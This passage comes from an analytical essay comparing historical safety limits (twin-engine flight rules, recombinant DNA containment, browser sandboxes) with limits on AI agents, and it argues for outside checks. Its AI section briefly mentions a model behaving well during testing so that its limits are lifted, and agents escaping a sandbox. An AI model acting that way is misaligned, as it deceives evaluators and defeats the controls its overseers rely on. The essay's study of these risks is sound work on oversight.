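A US rule from 1953 required two-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. This made many ocean routes longer or impossible for them. By the 1980s, jet engines were far more reliable than the piston engines of 1953, and airlines wanted to replace three- and four-engine planes with cheaper two-engine ones.

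The FAA widened the limit in steps, under rules known as ETOPS. In 1985 it set conditions for flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 for up to 180 minutes. An airline normally needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before it could move to 180. The main measurement was how often engines shut down in flight, and the standard was about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for anything longer.

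Under these numbers, the standard became stricter as the limit widened. If a twin-engine plane makes a ten-hour flight with engines that only just meet the 120-minute standard, the chance that one of the two shuts down is 2 × 10 × 0.00005, or one in 1,000. The chance that the other then fails during a two-hour diversion is 2 × 0.00005, or one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the plane loses both engines about once in 10 million flights. The same calculation gives about one in 40 million for the 180-minute standard and one in 90 million for 330-minute diversions, which the FAA first approved for some Boeing 777s in 2011.

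The FAA let airlines have only part of the benefit of better engines and kept the rest as extra safety. Total risk has fallen, though by less than the risk per flight, because twin-engine planes now make most ocean crossings. In the simple model of a company that chooses its own level of access, a safer agent instead led to larger expected losses.

The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. Regulators knew that both can fail for a shared reason, so they discouraged airlines from letting the same mechanic do the same job on both engines before a flight. Even so, in 2001 an Air Transat Airbus carrying 306 people lost both engines over the Atlantic to a shared cause, a fuel leak. The pilots glided to the Azores and everyone survived. No airliner on one of these extended flights is known to have crashed because both engines failed for unrelated reasons.

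Regulators have also disagreed about how much evidence is enough. In 1995 the FAA approved the new Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport from its first day in service, because Boeing had completed an intensive test programme in place of years of airline experience. European regulators started it at 120 minutes and required a year of service before allowing 180. Both sets of conditions were public, so outsiders could check them. Outsiders could not do this when Waymo returned to freeways in July 2026.

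### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different species, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. Guidelines issued by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in June 1976 banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms.

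The guidelines also let researchers work at a lower level of containment if they used a specially weakened strain of bacteria. One such strain, χ1776, needed nutrients that are rarely found outside the laboratory. NIH was in effect letting scientists use a safer organism in place of a restriction on the environment, after a committee had examined the evidence that the organism was safer. An agent's supplier could make the same kind of case to the shop.

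Scientists complained about the delays, and companies wanted to make drugs such as insulin. Meanwhile, a 1977 workshop concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less easily than the virus did, and usually not at all. NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and again in the early 1980s, until most routine experiments were exempt.

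The main papers on the mouse experiment came out in March 1979, after the guidelines were first relaxed. Critics objected that little could be learned about other organisms from one weakened strain and one virus. But no known epidemic has come from these experiments. The guidelines still exist, and local committees review the riskier work.

NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines only on institutions that took its money, which included most universities. Private companies complied voluntarily. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approvals he needed, and lost some of his NIH funding.

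### Web browser sandboxes

Web browsers constantly run code written by strangers. When Google launched Chrome in 2008, it put the part that reads web pages into a sandbox with almost no access to the computer. If a page needs a file, the sandboxed part must get it through a separate, more trusted program. An attacker who finds a flaw in the page-reading code must find a second flaw to get out of the sandbox.

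This restriction has tightened over time. Chrome at first let plug-ins such as Java run outside the sandbox because many websites needed them, but it stopped supporting that kind of plug-in in 2015. In 2018, after researchers discovered that processor flaws let one program read another's secrets, Chrome began keeping each website in its own process on desktop computers. Google accepted the resulting 10–13% increase in memory use. Other browsers made similar changes.

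Attackers still escape Chrome's sandbox. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky found spies using a flaw that bypassed it on Windows. Google fixed the flaw within days and sent the update to users automatically. The sandbox has lasted because engineers keep fixing it and because Google pays outsiders to break it, with rewards of up to $250,000 for the best escapes.

Google's browser sandbox and DJI's drone fence were both voluntary limits, but the sandbox grew stronger while the fence disappeared. One likely reason is that the fence protected people in aircraft and drone pilots wanted to get through it, whereas browser users don't want a strange website to read their files. Most of them don't know the sandbox is there, and they never have to ask anyone to unlock it.

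### The cases side by side

| Limit | Who set it | What pushed against it | Evidence before it loosened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No O-ring damage on the shuttle | NASA | Launch schedule and budget | Mainly earlier flights that had returned safely | Loss of Challenger |
| Hardware interlocks on radiation machines | Manufacturers | Cost, and trust in software | An analysis that left out software errors | Six overdoses, then a regulator's order to add interlocks |
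| Isolation of control systems | Plant operators | Demand for live data and remote repairs | None in most cases | Worms and break-ins, then stricter rules for nuclear plants |
| DJI's no-fly zones | DJI | Over a million unlock requests a year | A year in Europe, with no published figures | No clear lasting change in reported sightings |
| GPT-3 waiting list and reviews | OpenAI | Demand from developers, and competitors | 17 months of supervised use, with no published pass mark | No known disaster, and wider access each year |
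| Distance of twin-engine airliners from an airport | US regulators | Fuel costs and route lengths | Engine shutdown rates against a published standard | Wider limits, with no known crash from unrelated engine failures |
| Recombinant DNA containment | NIH | Delays to research, and commercial interest | Experiments and expert reviews, some published late | Most work exempt, with reviews kept for riskier work |
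| Browser sandboxes | Browser makers | Speed, memory and plug-ins | Does not apply, because the limit tightened | Fewer ways out, and regular repairs |

### How well the cases carry over to AI

Published cases can make operating limits seem to fail more often than they do, because disasters lead to investigations, books and lawsuits, while a limit that works for forty years is rarely written about. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 limits wear away and cause an accident. If half of those accidents become case studies, and so does one in every 100 limits that held, there will be about 25 case studies of failure and 10 of success. A reader would think that about 70% of limits fail, when the true figure is 5%. Rasmussen and Vaughan both built their theories on accidents, so their work is a better guide to how limits fail than to how often.

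Most of the machines also did nothing to get past their limits. A capable model might behave well during testing in order to have its limits lifted, which an aircraft engine can't do. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox without help from a careless manager. For such models, the browser sandbox and the control systems are the closest comparisons, because intelligent attackers were trying to defeat both. The Therac-25 is probably a closer comparison for the refund agent, whose most likely faults are misreading a receipt or falling for a trick.

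AI also changes faster than aircraft. An airline's engines stayed much the same during its year at the 120-minute limit, whereas the shop's supplier may update the model every month. Rasmussen cites an estimate that regulators typically need six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, while the Zero Energy network went from secure to beaten within a few months.

Evidence does accumulate faster for AI agents than for aircraft engines, though. At the 180-minute standard, an engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours, so collecting even five shutdowns takes a large fleet. A popular AI agent can do 50,000 tasks in a morning. A company can therefore gather evidence about common failures before the next update, but not about harm that takes years to appear.

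### What the lasting limits had in common

The aviation limit had an outside regulator and a number that anyone could check, and an airline that fell below the standard could lose its permission to fly the route. NIH had outside authority and could withdraw funding, but its evidence was a set of experiments with no single measure of safety. Browser makers had no regulator and faced no fine, but attackers and paid researchers kept testing the sandbox and showing them where it failed.

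Each of the lasting limits had somebody who could discover that it was failing and get it fixed, and who gained nothing from loosening it, though not all of them had a regulator. By contrast, NASA's safety offices depended on the programmes they checked. AECL's customers and the Canadian government found the right remedy for the Therac-25 in 1985, but AECL didn't adopt it until the FDA insisted.

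Eight cases can't establish much. Outside bodies set two of the three limits that lasted or were widened on evidence, and none of the five that were loosened in other ways. If the two limits set by outside bodies had been placed at random among the eight, both would have been in the first group about 11% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because it is easy to find a shared feature once the outcomes are known. The case for outside checks rests more on the mechanism, which the Therac-25 and shuttle cases show in detail, than on these counts.

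A better study would choose its cases before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could list every operating limit that AI companies announce in a given year, with its stated reason and the condition for changing it, and check each one three years later. If 30 out of 100 limits had loosened without published evidence, the true rate would probably be between about 21% and 40%. Companies already announce enough limits on their agents to start this list.
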